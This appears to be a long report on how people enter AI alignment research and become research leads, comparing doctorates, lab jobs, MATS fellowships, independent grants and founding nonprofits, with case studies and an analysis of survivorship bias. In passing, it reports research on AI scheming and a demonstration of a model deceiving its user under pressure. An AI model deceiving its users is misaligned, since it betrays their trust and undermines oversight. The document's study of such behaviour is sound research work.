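Marks came to alignment from a subject that has almost nothing to do with language models, so whatever he gained from it must have been more general. He had spent years on a hard problem under a supervisor and was presumably used to being stuck. He was also at ease with mathematics, which interpretability uses a good deal. His doctorate also qualified him for a postdoc, so he could start in the new field as a paid researcher.

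He still had to learn machine learning. The MATS programme lasted thirteen weeks, five online and eight in Berkeley, and the postdoc came after that. By January 2025, about two and a half years after he entered, he was advising others on what to study, while a new doctoral student at the same point would still be early in a thesis. His earlier research training probably explains the difference, though he may simply learn quickly.

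Nanda is also a mathematician by training and entered with only a first degree. Marks took at most four years and Nanda at most five, so we can't tell who was faster. Their careers don't show that a doctorate in another science saves more time after entry than it takes beforehand. People who move into alignment from another field have already spent those years for other reasons. The two cases give a student who already wants to work on alignment no reason to study number theory first.

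Earlier experience also changes what someone gets from the same post. Raffel, who joined the Google residency straight after his doctorate, compared it to the first year of a doctorate without classes for people new to machine learning, and to one of the later years for those who, like him, already had research experience. The later years are closer to independent work. Someone who moves in from another career can start further ahead if they have already led research. Ganguli, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, directed research at Stanford before he joined Anthropic and went on to start a team.

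Employers seem to welcome people from other fields at the junior level. Anthropic says that applicants to its fellowship need no doctorate, machine-learning experience or published papers, and that people from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity have done well in it. But OpenAI's advertisement for a technical lead lists years of safety experience, which suggests that someone from another field would normally have to work in alignment for a while before leading.

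### Luck, timing and ability

Nanda attributes becoming team lead mostly to luck. The clearest example is that he could not have known the previous lead would step down. He wasn't sure he would be good at running the team, but he accepted because the worst that could happen seemed fairly mild. He thinks people can improve their chances of being lucky by meeting others and accepting unusual opportunities.

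But a vacancy only helps someone the company would consider for the post. In an older field, a team at a large company would have had several people with ten years' experience, and a newcomer in his mid-twenties would have had little chance. Few people had worked on interpretability that long, and Nanda's early start at Anthropic had given him more experience in it than most of the people DeepMind could have chosen.

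The role of his ability is harder to isolate, because we know about him only because things went well. Jane Street offered him a job before he had any success in alignment, which is some evidence of ability, since trading firms of that kind are very selective. But they hire many people each year, and hardly any of them run research teams at 26, so that sort of ability can't be the whole explanation. His liking for supervision may matter more, since a team that has lost its leader needs someone who wants the job. The vacancy can't explain why he still had the job in 2026.

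Olah did not need a vacancy because he founded his team. Timing helped him even more than it helped Nanda. When he joined Google Brain, it had about 30 people and no senior expert in his kind of interpretability to lead the work instead. His luck was mostly in whom he met, such as Nielsen, who happened to be running a seminar in Toronto just as deep learning was taking off. There was also evidence of his ability, since the Thiel Fellowship had selected him before he worked on machine learning and Bengio had accepted him without a degree.

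Olah doesn't recommend his route to most people. He tells almost everyone who emails him about skipping university to go, because few people work hard without outside pressure. He also warns that almost all US work visas require a degree. He entered on a visa for people of "extraordinary ability", which most 20-year-olds from abroad couldn't obtain.

Marks arrived later than the other two. His MATS cohort had 31 fellows, according to MATS's *Sam Marks*, and by then the company teams he might join already existed. There is no public account of how his team started or whether he replaced anyone, so the role of chance is unknown. Of the three, his case is the most encouraging for a newcomer because it depended least on being first.

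Anthropic's interpretability team, which Nanda joined as about the fourth member, had grown to more than 25 people by September 2025. If its head left, a fellow who had joined a few months earlier would be competing with all of them for the position.

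## Short fellowships and independent grants

A personal grant lets a researcher become independent without waiting for the head of a team to leave. Often a fellowship comes first and provides a mentor and a first project. A funder then pays the researcher, for a few months or a year, to work on their own questions with little or no supervision. This can make someone independent within a year or two of entering the field, when a doctoral student who started at the same time may still be working on a supervisor's idea. Grant recipients still have nobody to direct, though, so the time they spend this way counts toward both measures of how long it takes to become a research lead.

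### What MATS supplies

MATS has trained 446 fellows in four years. For summer 2026, it offered a twelve-week program in Berkeley, London or remotely, with a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. Every fellow gets a mentor and a research manager. About three-quarters go on to a funded extension of six to twelve months, so most fellows have nine to fifteen months of support, compared with four or five months for fellows at Anthropic and OpenAI.

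MATS chooses its mentors before its fellows, and the mentors then pick people who suit their research, so a fellow's first project usually belongs to the mentor's agenda. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants, with rates ranging from 2.6% to 33% across mentors. Neel Nanda gave his candidates a month of remote lessons and a short research sprint, then used the results to decide whom to keep. Fellows also had to present their findings and write a research plan, which former fellows graded. Writing the plan was probably their main practice in choosing research questions.

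MATS surveyed that intake. The median fellow credited their research manager with ten extra productive hours and valued the help at a modest $1,000. Mentoring mattered more, and 38% of fellows called it the most valuable part of the programme. Twenty-four percent said that without MATS they would have been doing alignment research on their own with no mentor.

By the end of the fellowship, fellows worried less about finding mentors and collaborators and more about funding. Over 60% still saw their publication record as an obstacle. Twelve weeks is a short time to publish anything, and a fellow without an extension or a job offer has to convince a funder almost immediately.

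### What individual grants pay

For years, the Long-Term Future Fund was the obvious funder to try. It began in 2017 and specialised in small, early and speculative projects. EA Funds, which runs it, counts more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of a little under $43,000. In *April 2023*, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported 327 grants over sixteen months, averaging about $37,000, and a 37% acceptance rate.

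These averages cover organisations and students as well as independent researchers. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) describes a round of grants ranging from $2,491 for writing a single paper to $250,000 for a doctorate. Adam Shimi, who had recently finished a doctorate in another part of computer science, got $60,000 for a year of independent alignment research. Alexander Turner got $30,000 to formalise the problem of stopping AI systems from causing unwanted side effects. Researchers who wanted to continue applied again. Tegan McCaslin, who worked on forecasting AI, received $80,401 in that round, her third grant for independent research from the fund.

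The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund decided to close it in 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's head, Caleb Parikh, explained that other funders had moved into the area and that he and his colleagues wanted to do other work. He also mentioned legal trouble, and said that some of the grants he was keenest on, including grants to individuals, had taken up disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for the charity behind the fund.

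About three-quarters of the roughly $3.7 million left will go to existing applicants and to projects on Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several funders choose projects together. Lightcone Commons expects to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round. The rest of the $3.7 million is seed money for a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, whose grants will typically be below $150,000. Individuals can apply to both. However, EA Funds argues that the field already has plenty of programmes for developing people and too few new organisations, so the successor may prefer founders to applicants who only want a salary.

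Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds people at an earlier stage through its *Career development and transition funding*. Applicants write a proposal of up to 250 words and set their own budget, as there is no standard amount. The funder aims to answer within six weeks. Its examples include a physicist who spends six months teaching himself machine learning and trying interpretability projects, a software engineer who studies for three months, and a professor on a one-year sabbatical. It also pays for degrees and sometimes funds the same person twice. Cecil Abungu, who works on AI governance, got one grant in 2020 and another in late 2021 for his doctorate.

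The physicist in that example has a kind of independence because he decides what to work on for six months, but those months are meant to prepare him for something else. The Long-Term Future Fund's grants to people like Shimi and Turner paid for the research itself.

### Wentworth and Bloom

John Wentworth left a data science job in late 2018, tried a few things over the following year, and settled on alignment. He received his first grant in late 2019. He never went to graduate school, though he says his undergraduate courses were a lot like a doctoral programme. In 2021, when he published *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, he was 29, was setting his own research agenda, and expected to make about $90,000 that year.

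Each grant application took Wentworth about a day, and a decision usually came within a month or so. Becoming someone the funder will back takes longer. Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, told him that successful applicants usually had one of three things: an application that showed real understanding of the problem, a reference from someone the managers trusted, or public writing that showed the same understanding. Wentworth thought newcomers would mostly have to rely on public writing, because very few people explain themselves well enough in an application and newcomers know nobody who can vouch for them. He had posted a fair amount on LessWrong, a forum that many alignment researchers use, before he left his job.

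In spring 2021 the fund gave Wentworth $35,000 to test his "natural abstraction hypothesis", roughly the idea that the concepts people use are natural enough that a trained model would arrive at similar ones. Four of the six managers gave the application the highest possible score. Evan Hubinger, who wrote up the decision, liked the project but said he would have supported Wentworth anyway. He thought researchers who had already done good work should have "a sort of tenure", so that they felt free to pursue ideas other people found unexciting. Funders have little to judge a beginner on except the plan, so grantees get more freedom as their record grows, even if every grant is the same size.

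Wentworth doesn't say when he graduated. If he graduated at about 22, he became independent five or six years after his first degree. He entered alignment in 2018 or earlier if his forum posts count as published work, and in late 2019 if they don't. In 2021, after two years of independence, he mentioned nobody working for him, so he was not a research lead in the strict sense. The time he took to become one is therefore unknown from either starting date.

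Joseph Bloom studied computational biology and statistics at Melbourne, completed most of a one-year business analytics course, and worked for two years at a start-up that studied proteins. In *Joseph Bloom on choosing AI alignment over bio* (2023), an interview by his brother, he says that an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was very pessimistic about AI, frightened him into reconsidering his career. He quit a few months later, in 2022, with a retraining grant funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt that November. He spent two or three months comparing AI safety with work on engineered pandemics before choosing AI safety.

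Google DeepMind interviewed Bloom in 2023 and turned him down. He raised $51,400 on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, nearly all of it from two people who gave $25,000 each. That winter, after receiving the grant, he joined MATS as a fellow under Nanda. By June 2024 he was mentoring Matthew Clarke, a computational biologist who had himself mentored postdocs. Bloom also co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools. He later ran a team at the UK AI Security Institute that looks inside models for signs of deception, and the MATS profile *Joseph Bloom* now lists his title there as Head of Model Transparency.

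| | John Wentworth | Joseph Bloom |
|---|---|---|
| First degree | Year unknown, perhaps 2013 or 2014 | About 2019, judging by what he did next |
| Entry | 2018 or earlier, or late 2019 | 2022 |
| First grant for his own research | Late 2019 | 2023 |
| First role directing others | Unknown | 2024 if mentoring counts, otherwise 2026 at the latest |
| Years since first degree | Unknown | About 5, or up to 7 |
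| Years since entry | Unknown | 2, or up to 4 |

Bloom became a research lead two to four years after entering the field, about as long as the company leads took. He and Wentworth had both worked as data scientists, and both think their earlier experience helped, though they became independent before they had much experience of alignment. Bloom says his start-up years taught him to build something without waiting for another person and to argue that it is worth building. Wentworth complained that the field recruited mostly undergraduates, although much alignment research benefits from a broad technical background that takes years to acquire. A new graduate with the same grants might well do worse.

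### Working alone

Bloom published an unusually frank progress report for his donors. He had planned to study how small models trained on recorded play in a simple grid-based game represent their goals, with the larger aim of helping to detect misalignment. Several attempts to trace a model's internal algorithms failed, partly because his intuitions about how it stored information were wrong. He and Jay Bailey, a software engineer separately funded to work on Bloom's agenda, eventually found some of these representations and altered them. With Matthew Watkins, he showed that a language model stores information about how words are spelled in a form that researchers can edit.

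The work went more slowly than he expected, and neither write-up attracted much attention on LessWrong. He had bet that language models would be very hard to interpret, so he chose smaller ones, but others made fast progress on language models in the meantime. Researchers he consulted were positive about his results but thought the pace might mean he should change direction. He concluded that he had learned a lot but couldn't claim to have advanced alignment much.

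So he switched to sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features that people can often recognise, such as words beginning with M. Before switching, he asked his two main donors, who seem to have been easy-going, and they agreed. On the strict definition, a grantee who checks a new question with the funder is a little less independent than one with Wentworth's "tenure".

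When Bloom was raising the money, donors asked him about mentoring. He told them that one well-respected researcher thought he might be learning more alone than he would at an organisation, and that Nanda disagreed. Within months he was working under Nanda, who expects his fellows to publish academic papers. Nanda's view looks stronger in this case, though Bloom came to him with a year of practice and a record of work on TransformerLens, an interpretability tool that Nanda also worked on. Ryan Kidd of MATS has a similar view about most people. He thinks that producing a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship, because some of the knowledge is hard to write down, and that independent research is a worse option for many of the capable people MATS rejects.

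Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund had seen the same problems. One of them, Adam Gleave, demanded more of long-term independent projects because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. He made an exception for Shimi, whose isolation worried him less. Shimi had learned to do research during his doctorate, was getting about an hour of informal mentoring a week from Hubinger, and wanted to join an organisation but was struggling to find a post during the pandemic.

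The manager who assessed McCaslin's third grant listed other dangers of working independently. A researcher's work can drift away from what the field needs. They may get little feedback on their projects or their skills. Good work can also go unread because no organisation circulates it. The manager thought McCaslin had avoided the drift but that her work deserved more readers, and suggested she post more of it before it was finished.

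A grantee can fix most of this without anyone's permission. Wentworth points out that experienced researchers ignore most posts but are much more likely to comment if someone writes to ask them. An hour a week, which Hubinger gave Shimi, is a smaller favour than full supervision. Someone with a clear project can also find collaborators fairly easily, as Bloom did with two co-authors, but an equally new collaborator may share the same wrong intuitions.

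A shared office also helps. Commenting on Manifund about a proposed office in Sydney, Kidd said that such places give independent researchers a strong community, and he thought $5,000 for two months, or $30,000 for a year, was cheap. But $30,000 is most of an average Long-Term Future Fund grant, so grantees need a separate funder for the office or enough people to split the rent.

Some people end the isolation by taking a job. Bryce Cai received three to six months of funding from Coefficient Giving to move into AI safety, and planned to start with introductory projects in areas like interpretability. He dropped that plan when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship, and he later joined full time. He says the grant "took a large weight off [his] back" and that without it the move would have taken several months longer. The funder chose his story to advertise its grants,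 and his work is on AI and biology, not alignment. Still, the grant served its purpose by paying for him to be available when an employer appeared.

### Money for one person

Grantees have less control over how long their funding lasts. A researcher with a six-month grant has to start looking for the next one before the project has produced much, which encourages them to choose questions they can answer quickly. Bloom avoided this by winning a second grant, for six more months, before the first ran out. Overlapping grants don't always give a researcher more money or time, because Coefficient Giving asks recipients to report other income and may reduce or shorten its own grant in response. Grantees also can't do much if a funder collapses, as FTX did, or closes, as the Long-Term Future Fund is doing.

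Computing costs are another limit. Bloom had budgeted about $10,000 a year for computing, but after switching to sparse autoencoders he thought he might need two to five times as much. MATS now gives each fellow $12,000 for computing over twelve weeks.

The greatest difficulty for anyone who wants to become a research lead is the lack of people to lead. In the round that gave Wentworth $35,000, the Long-Term Future Fund also awarded David Krueger up to $200,000 to support doctoral students and buy computing power for his new group at Cambridge. Krueger could pay other people because he had a university post and students applying to work with him. An independent researcher has no institution through which to employ anyone, and would have to create or join one.

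Mentoring is a partial substitute for leading a team. Short programmes find the junior researchers, so the mentor needs no hiring budget. MATS also provides them with funding, housing, office space and research managers. It considers research and mentoring experience when choosing mentors, which puts recent grantees at a disadvantage, but 16 of its 23 mentors in the winter of 2023–24 had not mentored for it before. Bloom went from being Nanda's fellow to mentoring Clarke in about six months. He also mentored a group at LASR, another short research programme, which produced a paper on how the features found by sparse autoencoders can mislead. He had therefore directed other people's research before he ran a team at a government institute.

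## Founding or joining an early nonprofit

Grantees who want colleagues can set up a research nonprofit and hire some. The founder writes the plan, raises the money and recruits the staff, and so becomes a research lead when the first colleague starts work. Founders don't have to wait for a promotion or for the head of a team to leave. A company usually wants to see someone run a project before it gives them a team, but a founder needs only a funder and a few people willing to join, and can therefore become a research lead before having the skills for it.

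The first employees usually take longer. They start by working on the founder's agenda and become leads only if the organisation hires people to work under them and the founder lets them choose their own research questions. Both depend on the organisation growing.

### Hobbhahn and Hoogland

Marius Hobbhahn earned his first degree, in cognitive science, at Tübingen in 2018, and added degrees in computer science and machine learning. The Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus* dates his doctorate in Bayesian machine learning to 2020 to 2023. In July 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund gave him $30,103 for nine months of safety research alongside his doctorate. The fund's grant record, *Marius Hobbhahn*, mentions his earlier posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, so he entered the field in 2022 or slightly before.

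Hobbhahn's homepage also lists a part-time fellowship at Epoch, which studies trends in AI, and a project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers. He spent that winter as a MATS fellow under Evan Hubinger. In May 2023 he co-founded Apollo Research in London to detect AI systems that deceive the people overseeing them.

Apollo Research announced a starting team of eight, one of whom had yet to arrive. It had enough money to begin but was $1.4 million short for the first year. The following month Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, awarded slightly more than that, according to its grant page *Apollo Research*. It later added $2,178,700 in general support. Rethink Priorities, an established nonprofit, was the fiscal sponsor, meaning it lent Apollo its legal status. After a year Apollo had 15 full-time staff. In July 2026, just over three years in, it listed about 36 people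 besides Hobbhahn.

Jesse Hoogland has a background in physics, but the date of his degree is unknown. He was in the same MATS cohort as Hobbhahn and also worked under Hubinger. According to MATS's *Jesse Hoogland*, he became interested during the program in how AI systems develop during training, then helped organise two conferences that produced a research agenda called developmental interpretability. The agenda uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how structure forms inside a model as it trains.

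In October 2023 he co-founded Timaeus to pursue that agenda, with a team of four and a budget of $145,000. Nearly all of it came from a grant on Manifund, which Timaeus credited mainly to Hubinger, Ryan Kidd and two others. By early 2025 Timaeus had eight people, expected to have up to twelve soon, and had raised about $2.5 million for the year.

| | Marius Hobbhahn | Jesse Hoogland |
|---|---|---|
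| First degree | 2018 | Year unknown |
| Entry | 2022 or slightly earlier | Winter 2022–23 at the latest |
| First role directing others | May 2023, Apollo | October 2023, Timaeus |
| Colleagues after about one year | 14 | 7 |
| Colleagues after about three years | About 36 | Unknown |
| Years since first degree | 5 | Unknown |
| Years since entry | About 1, or slightly more | About 1, or slightly more |

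The headcounts include operations and policy staff, and Hobbhahn almost certainly doesn't direct everyone's research at Apollo himself. Timaeus turns three this month, but it may no longer be a separate organisation. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* mentions a "Resolution merger" when discussing its grant to Timaeus.

Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research and Beth Barnes founded METR, which tests what AI models can do. They are two of the field's best-known nonprofits. We don't have verified dates for the founders' degrees, entry into the field or first hires, so we can't calculate either measure of time for them. There are also no reliable staff numbers for either organisation after one and three years. Barnes supervised Hobbhahn's project at AI Safety Camp and published a paper with him in 2022, so she was directing other people's research by then, at least as a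 mentor. Redwood already had researchers mentoring for MATS in the winter of 2022–23.

### What the founders had to learn

When Apollo Research launched, its founders thought they were short of money and engineers, but had the capacity to manage more people and were not held back by conceptual questions. Several of the mistakes described in its first-year review were in planning and judgement (Apollo Research, 2024).

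The interpretability team tried to invent a new framework and an accompanying technique in about nine months. It moved on to large models before it was sure enough of its results on toy models, and most of the findings were negative. Another project was meant to show from start to finish how training a model on outcomes could make it deceptive. It was much bigger than the founders expected, so they cut it down to a small part of the original question. Judging the size of a problem is a large part of research taste. A doctoral student who misjudges it mostly loses their own time, while a founder also uses up the time of everyone on the project.

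Apollo also kept its interpretability work private for six months because it feared that publishing would help others build more capable models. The lack of outside feedback hurt more than the founders had expected, though they weren't sure the decision was wrong given what they knew at the time. For the first nine months they talked to experts informally but had no official advisers, which they considered a mistake. By April 2024 they had three, including Owain Evans, who runs his own research group.

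Inexperience doesn't explain all of this, since professors run overambitious projects too. The evaluations team did well in the same year. Its demonstration that a model under pressure would deceive its user was shown at the UK's AI Safety Summit and covered by the BBC.

Fundraising took Apollo Research's founders away from research, and some of the people they wanted to hire went to industry because Apollo couldn't make firm offers quickly enough or match the pay. Apollo's *18-month update* (2024) reported that the organization had dealt with most of the problems from its first year, but that fundraising still took a lot of time from technical work and management. Apollo then had about nine months of funding on average.

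Timaeus had similar trouble with much less money. Four months after its launch, it was paying well below the usual rates for safety research and had funds until October. It was mainly short of senior researchers who could set directions and lead projects. Its director, Hoogland, had been in the field for little more than a year, so he was probably looking for people with more experience than he had. In the meantime he could rely on Daniel Murfet, who runs a research group at the University of Melbourne and co-wrote two of the three papers that Timaeus listed from that period. Two of the three papers were mostly or entirely finished before Timaeus existed, so the early papers are weak evidence of how well Hoogland was running it.

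### The first employees

Some of Apollo Research's first employees had responsibility within months. In the summer of 2023, Apollo advertised for two to four people to join its evaluations team and named Mikita Balesni and Jérémy Scheurer as the researchers leading that work, with guidance from others. Both had been listed as research scientists at the launch. They were therefore in a position to direct new hires before they could choose the research questions, because the focus on deception was already fixed.

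Lee Sharkey had more freedom. He was research and strategy lead from the start, published his own interpretability agenda and supervised several MATS fellows' papers. By December 2024 he was chief strategy officer and led the interpretability team.

Apollo's staff has more than quadrupled since the launch, so the original eight might be expected to hold most of the senior posts now. In fact only three of them were on the staff list in July 2026: Hobbhahn, the chief operating officer Chris Akin, and Scheurer. Scheurer's title is "Member of Technical Staff", which he shares with most of the researchers and which doesn't show whether he leads anything. Charlotte Stix, who was not in the original team, was head of governance by December 2024 and is now chief governance officer. She rose through a new line of work that needed someone to run it, which may be a better opportunity for an early employee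 than waiting for the founder's own team to expand. (Her team works on policy, so she isn't an alignment lead in the strict sense.)

Early employees also carry much of the founder's risk. If the money runs out, they lose their jobs, and if the agenda changes, the work they were going to lead may be dropped.

### When a nonprofit changes course

Apollo's agenda did change after its launch, when interpretability was one of its two research areas. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes teams for monitoring, governance and research on scheming, Apollo's term for an AI system covertly pursuing its own goals. It describes no interpretability team, and Sharkey was no longer on the staff list by July. Apollo is best known for evaluating today's models, but that work is now its second priority, behind research on whether future models will scheme.

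Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was changing from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a company that can make a profit but has a stated public purpose. The founders thought that demand for safety testing was growing too fast for a nonprofit to meet. The fund 50Y led the first round of investment, and a new product team builds software that watches AI coding agents for dangerous behaviour. Apollo had raised the possibility of this change in 2023 but was wary of the incentives it would create. To protect its purpose, it has reserved a board seat for a director who is allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations.

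Hobbhahn remained chief executive, and at the end of September 2026 he published a post about testifying to the US Senate. His control over money and positions has grown every year, but it is less clear whether he still chooses research questions in any detail. A chief executive with investors, a product and offices in two countries has to leave much of that to others, so a founder's work can move away from research without a change of title.

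Other founders give up the title altogether. Thomas Larsen went through MATS twice, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation. MATS now describes him as a researcher at the AI Futures Project and a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi co-founded PRISM Eval, which built a system that automatically finds bad behaviour in models, and is now founding another company. Both measures of time would treat a founder who ran something for a year the same as one who still runs it.

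### Kidd's case for founders

In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd argues that too few people take this route because the field gives founders too little credit. He says that status, pay and access to good offices go mainly to researchers, and that the cautious, theoretical people who worry most about AI are seldom the type to start organisations. He also blames grantmakers for sometimes deliberately slowing the growth of new groups. He wants calls for proposals aimed at new organisations, more interviews with founders, and more support from incubators.

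Kidd's main evidence is that applications from prospective MATS fellows were growing 1.8-fold a year and those from mentors 2.2-fold, while the number of working researchers was growing only 1.25-fold. At 1.25-fold a year, the field would be about six times larger after eight years. He wants it to be ten to a hundred times larger, which he thinks will take new organisations as well as more hires at existing ones.

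He admits that the post is mostly "hot takes" and that he has a stake in the question because he helps run MATS. He was also one of the main donors behind Timaeus. The growth figures show that more people want to enter the field than it takes in, but they don't show that low status keeps founders away.

Neel Nanda replied that founding a safety organisation is very hard and he recommends it only after some experience in the field. Founders constantly have to judge what is worth doing, usually without a mentor, and often get no clear signal when they are wrong. He expects most attempts to found interpretability organisations to fail, and he thinks founding already has fairly high status. He struggled to think of a successful organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder.

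One commenter offered Apollo as a possible exception. Another pointed to Akin's experience, but a third noted that he seemed to have none in AI safety. Apollo did well under a chief executive who had been in the field for about a year, which would be unexpected under Nanda's rule, although its other researchers also had alignment backgrounds. But the mistakes its founders later described, such as projects of the wrong size and advisers appointed too late, are largely the ones Nanda warns about.

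Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, objected to growth as a goal. He argued that existing organisations such as Anthropic can absorb plenty of people, so new ones aren't needed for that, and that a field with money and prestige also attracts people who learn to look good to whoever is selecting them. A safety nonprofit has no customers to show whether its work is useful, as an ordinary start-up does, so he thinks its founder needs an independent understanding of the problem. He would look for evidence of that in the person's publications or in a long period under a good mentor. He expects young founders without that understanding to end up selling training tasks to the big AI companies, which he thinks would probably make things worse.

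Another commenter argued that if a nonprofit's only feedback comes from funders, AI companies and local prestige, a founder who mainly wants to build something large will drift towards what those sources favour. The commenter had more confidence in researchers who see work that needs doing, can't do it all themselves and reluctantly start a team. Someone else wrote that founders should look for problems everyone is neglecting instead of starting a fifth evaluations company. Kidd disagreed, saying there were only three or four evaluation organisations of any size and a great many models and risks to test.

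In a reply, the head of Redwood, evidently Shlegeris, questioned the distinction between founders and researchers. He said that a safety organisation's main product is often research, so it makes sense for its chief executive to spend a lot of time thinking about it. He admitted that he was more drawn to original intellectual work than was ideal for Redwood, and that the community's ideas about status probably distorted his choices. He also thought Kidd felt the status problem more than other heads of organisations, because people especially undervalue training programmes.

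Kidd accepted much of this. He agreed that strong researchers should found research organisations, and said the founders he thinks the field neglects are mainly those who build training programmes, advocacy groups and products. That leaves little disagreement about alignment leads, except over how much experience is enough. Kidd thinks founding, like research, is best learned by doing. He gave the example of Nanda, who by Kidd's account had few papers and little mentoring experience when MATS first approached him, and later became one of the field's most influential mentors. The example supports taking chances on inexperienced people, but Nanda took on a few fellows inside someone else's programme, which is much less risky than starting an organisation.

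MATS has since opened a track for founders, with mentors who run organisations. This might address part of Nanda's objection, because participants would have someone experienced to consult.

### Whether founding makes leads

Before Apollo, Hobbhahn had supervised four student theses, led the team of twelve behind a doctoral symposium and started a scheme that matched newcomers with senior researchers. Hoogland had helped to run two conferences. Hubinger had watched both of them work for months, and he then helped to fund Timaeus. People like this might well have been given teams elsewhere within a few years, in which case founding mostly made them leads sooner. Prospect's *Can we make AI safe* called Hobbhahn one of the field's leaders when he was 27.

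Still, the founders learned on the job. After the first year, Apollo's leaders shared work earlier and talked to advisers regularly, and they reported that both changes helped. They also narrowed their projects, though by their own account without making them less ambitious. This self-assessment appeared in a document that also asked for donations, but they had admitted the original mistakes in a similar document, which makes the account more believable. They seem less likely to have learned to hire or plan a budget as junior members of a company team.

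A fair test would compare founders with equally promising people who joined existing teams. It would also have to include people who tried to found something and failed, who are easily missed. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, but following all 58 fellows in the MATS cohort that included Hobbhahn and Hoogland would be a reasonable start.

The founders' short times since entry need careful interpretation. Marks probably learned much of what he needed before he was given a team, while Hobbhahn learned some of it afterwards, with staff already depending on him. Counting Hobbhahn's time until December 2024, when Apollo's leaders thought they had corrected most of their early mistakes, gives about two and a half years instead of one. That is close to Bloom's two to four years and not obviously faster than the company route.

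## How many entrants become leads, and how long it took those who did

Nine research leads from the four routes have usable career dates. The count excludes John Wentworth, because there is no record of a team working for him, and Logan Graham, because his team at Anthropic doesn't do alignment research in the strict sense. Most of the nine have gaps in their records, so the table uses the earliest and latest dates that fit, which gives Rohin Shah, for example, a range of four to eight years.

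| Route | Research leads | Years since entry: range | Years since entry: median | Years since first degree: range | Years since first degree: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | Leike, Shah, Krueger | 0 to 8 | 3 to 8 | 7 or more (Shah), 8 or more (Krueger) | 7 or more |
| Company laboratory | Olah, Nanda, Marks | 1 to 6 | 1 to 5 | 5 or fewer (Nanda), probably 4 or more (Marks) | Unknown |
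| Fellowship or grant | Bloom | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 5 to 7 | 5 to 7 |
| Early nonprofit | Hobbhahn, Hoogland | About 1 | About 1 | 5 (Hobbhahn) | 5 |
| All nine | | 0 to 8 | 1 to 5 | 5 or fewer, up to 8 or more | 5 or more |

The overall median time from entry to becoming a lead is about three years if we take the middle of each person's range. It would be one year if everyone with an uncertain date became a lead as early as possible, and five years if they all did so as late as possible, but neither is likely.

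The times counted from the first degree are less complete and less exact. Only Hobbhahn's is close to exact, and three of the nine people have no figure because Olah has no degree and the years of Leike's and Hoogland's degrees are unknown. The median for the other six is at least five years, with no known upper limit because Shah took at least seven years and Krueger at least eight.

These nine people are in the table because their careers are publicly documented, so they aren't a representative sample of research leads, let alone of entrants. A less famous lead at a large company might have taken twice as long with no public record of it. The routes also overlap. Hobbhahn founded Apollo in the year he finished a doctorate, Marks already had one, and four of the nine (Marks, Bloom, Hobbhahn and Hoogland) had been MATS fellows. So a particular person can't use the table to work out whether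 they would become a lead sooner by founding a nonprofit than by doing a doctorate.

Wentworth would be on the list if mentoring a fellow counted as directing a researcher. According to MATS, Thomas Larsen was his fellow in summer 2022, less than three years after Wentworth's first grant.

### Survivor bias and right-censoring

This table has the same survivorship bias as the evidence about doctorates, because everyone in it has led research. It leaves out, for example, a student who started a doctorate in the same year as Shah and never directed anyone, or a grantee whose funding ran out. Adding such people wouldn't change how long the nine took, but it would change how useful those times are to someone deciding whether to start. The table could look the same whether one entrant in fifty or half of all entrants became leads after three years.

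Leaving out failed founders barely changes the measured time to become a lead, because they also became leads quickly, but it hides how often the job ends soon afterwards.

Right-censoring affects the data on research leads as it did the data on Chandar Lab's students, because many entrants are still working toward the role. Suppose ten people enter alignment in the same month, and three years later two of them have just begun to direct other researchers. The cohort's median is the time by which five of the ten have become leads, so it is longer than three years, and nobody can yet say how much longer. The mean time among the two leads is three years, but reporting that as the time it takes to become a lead would leave out the other eight. If fewer than five of the ten ever lead research, the cohort will never have a median.

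Suppose somebody keeps following the ten for another three years.

| Year | In the field and not yet leads | Become leads | Leave the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Four of the ten entrants (40%) have become leads. Excluding the two who left, the figure is four of eight, and the cohort seems to have reached its median time to becoming a lead at six years. The mean time among those who became leads has risen from 3 years to 4.25, though nobody got slower.

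The standard method in medical trials counts each patient for as long as there are data on them, including those who drop out or are still alive when the trial ends. By this method, eight of the ten entrants got through year three without becoming leads, five of the six still counted got through year five, and four of five got through year six. Multiplying these fractions gives 53%, so an estimated 47% become leads by the end of year six. The method assumes that the two who left would have done as well as those who stayed. That is doubtful, because people often leave when things are going badly, though a company might also have hired away the best of them. The share of all ten entrants who became leads, 40%, is the better figure for somebody deciding whether to enter the field, since they might leave too.

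Growth in the number of entrants makes current leads look even faster. Suppose ten people entered in 2020 and a hundred in 2024, and in both groups a tenth become leads after two years and another tenth after six. By late 2026, the 2020 group has produced one lead after two years and one after six, while the 2024 group has produced ten after two years. Those twelve leads took 2.3 years on average. The average for everyone who will eventually lead is four years, because ten more people from the 2024 group will become leads in 2030.

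Something like this may explain why the later entrants among the nine seem to have become leads faster. The five who entered in 2020 or later all took five years or less. Anyone who entered in 2022 and needs eight years won't become a lead until 2030, so they can't be in the table yet.

### What fellowships report about their alumni

To find the share of entrants who become leads, you need a list of entrants. Doctoral programmes don't record which students intend to work on alignment, and companies don't publish the names of everyone they hire. Fellowships do know whom they admitted, and MATS has published more about its alumni than other fellowships have, but its figures don't include a count of research leads.

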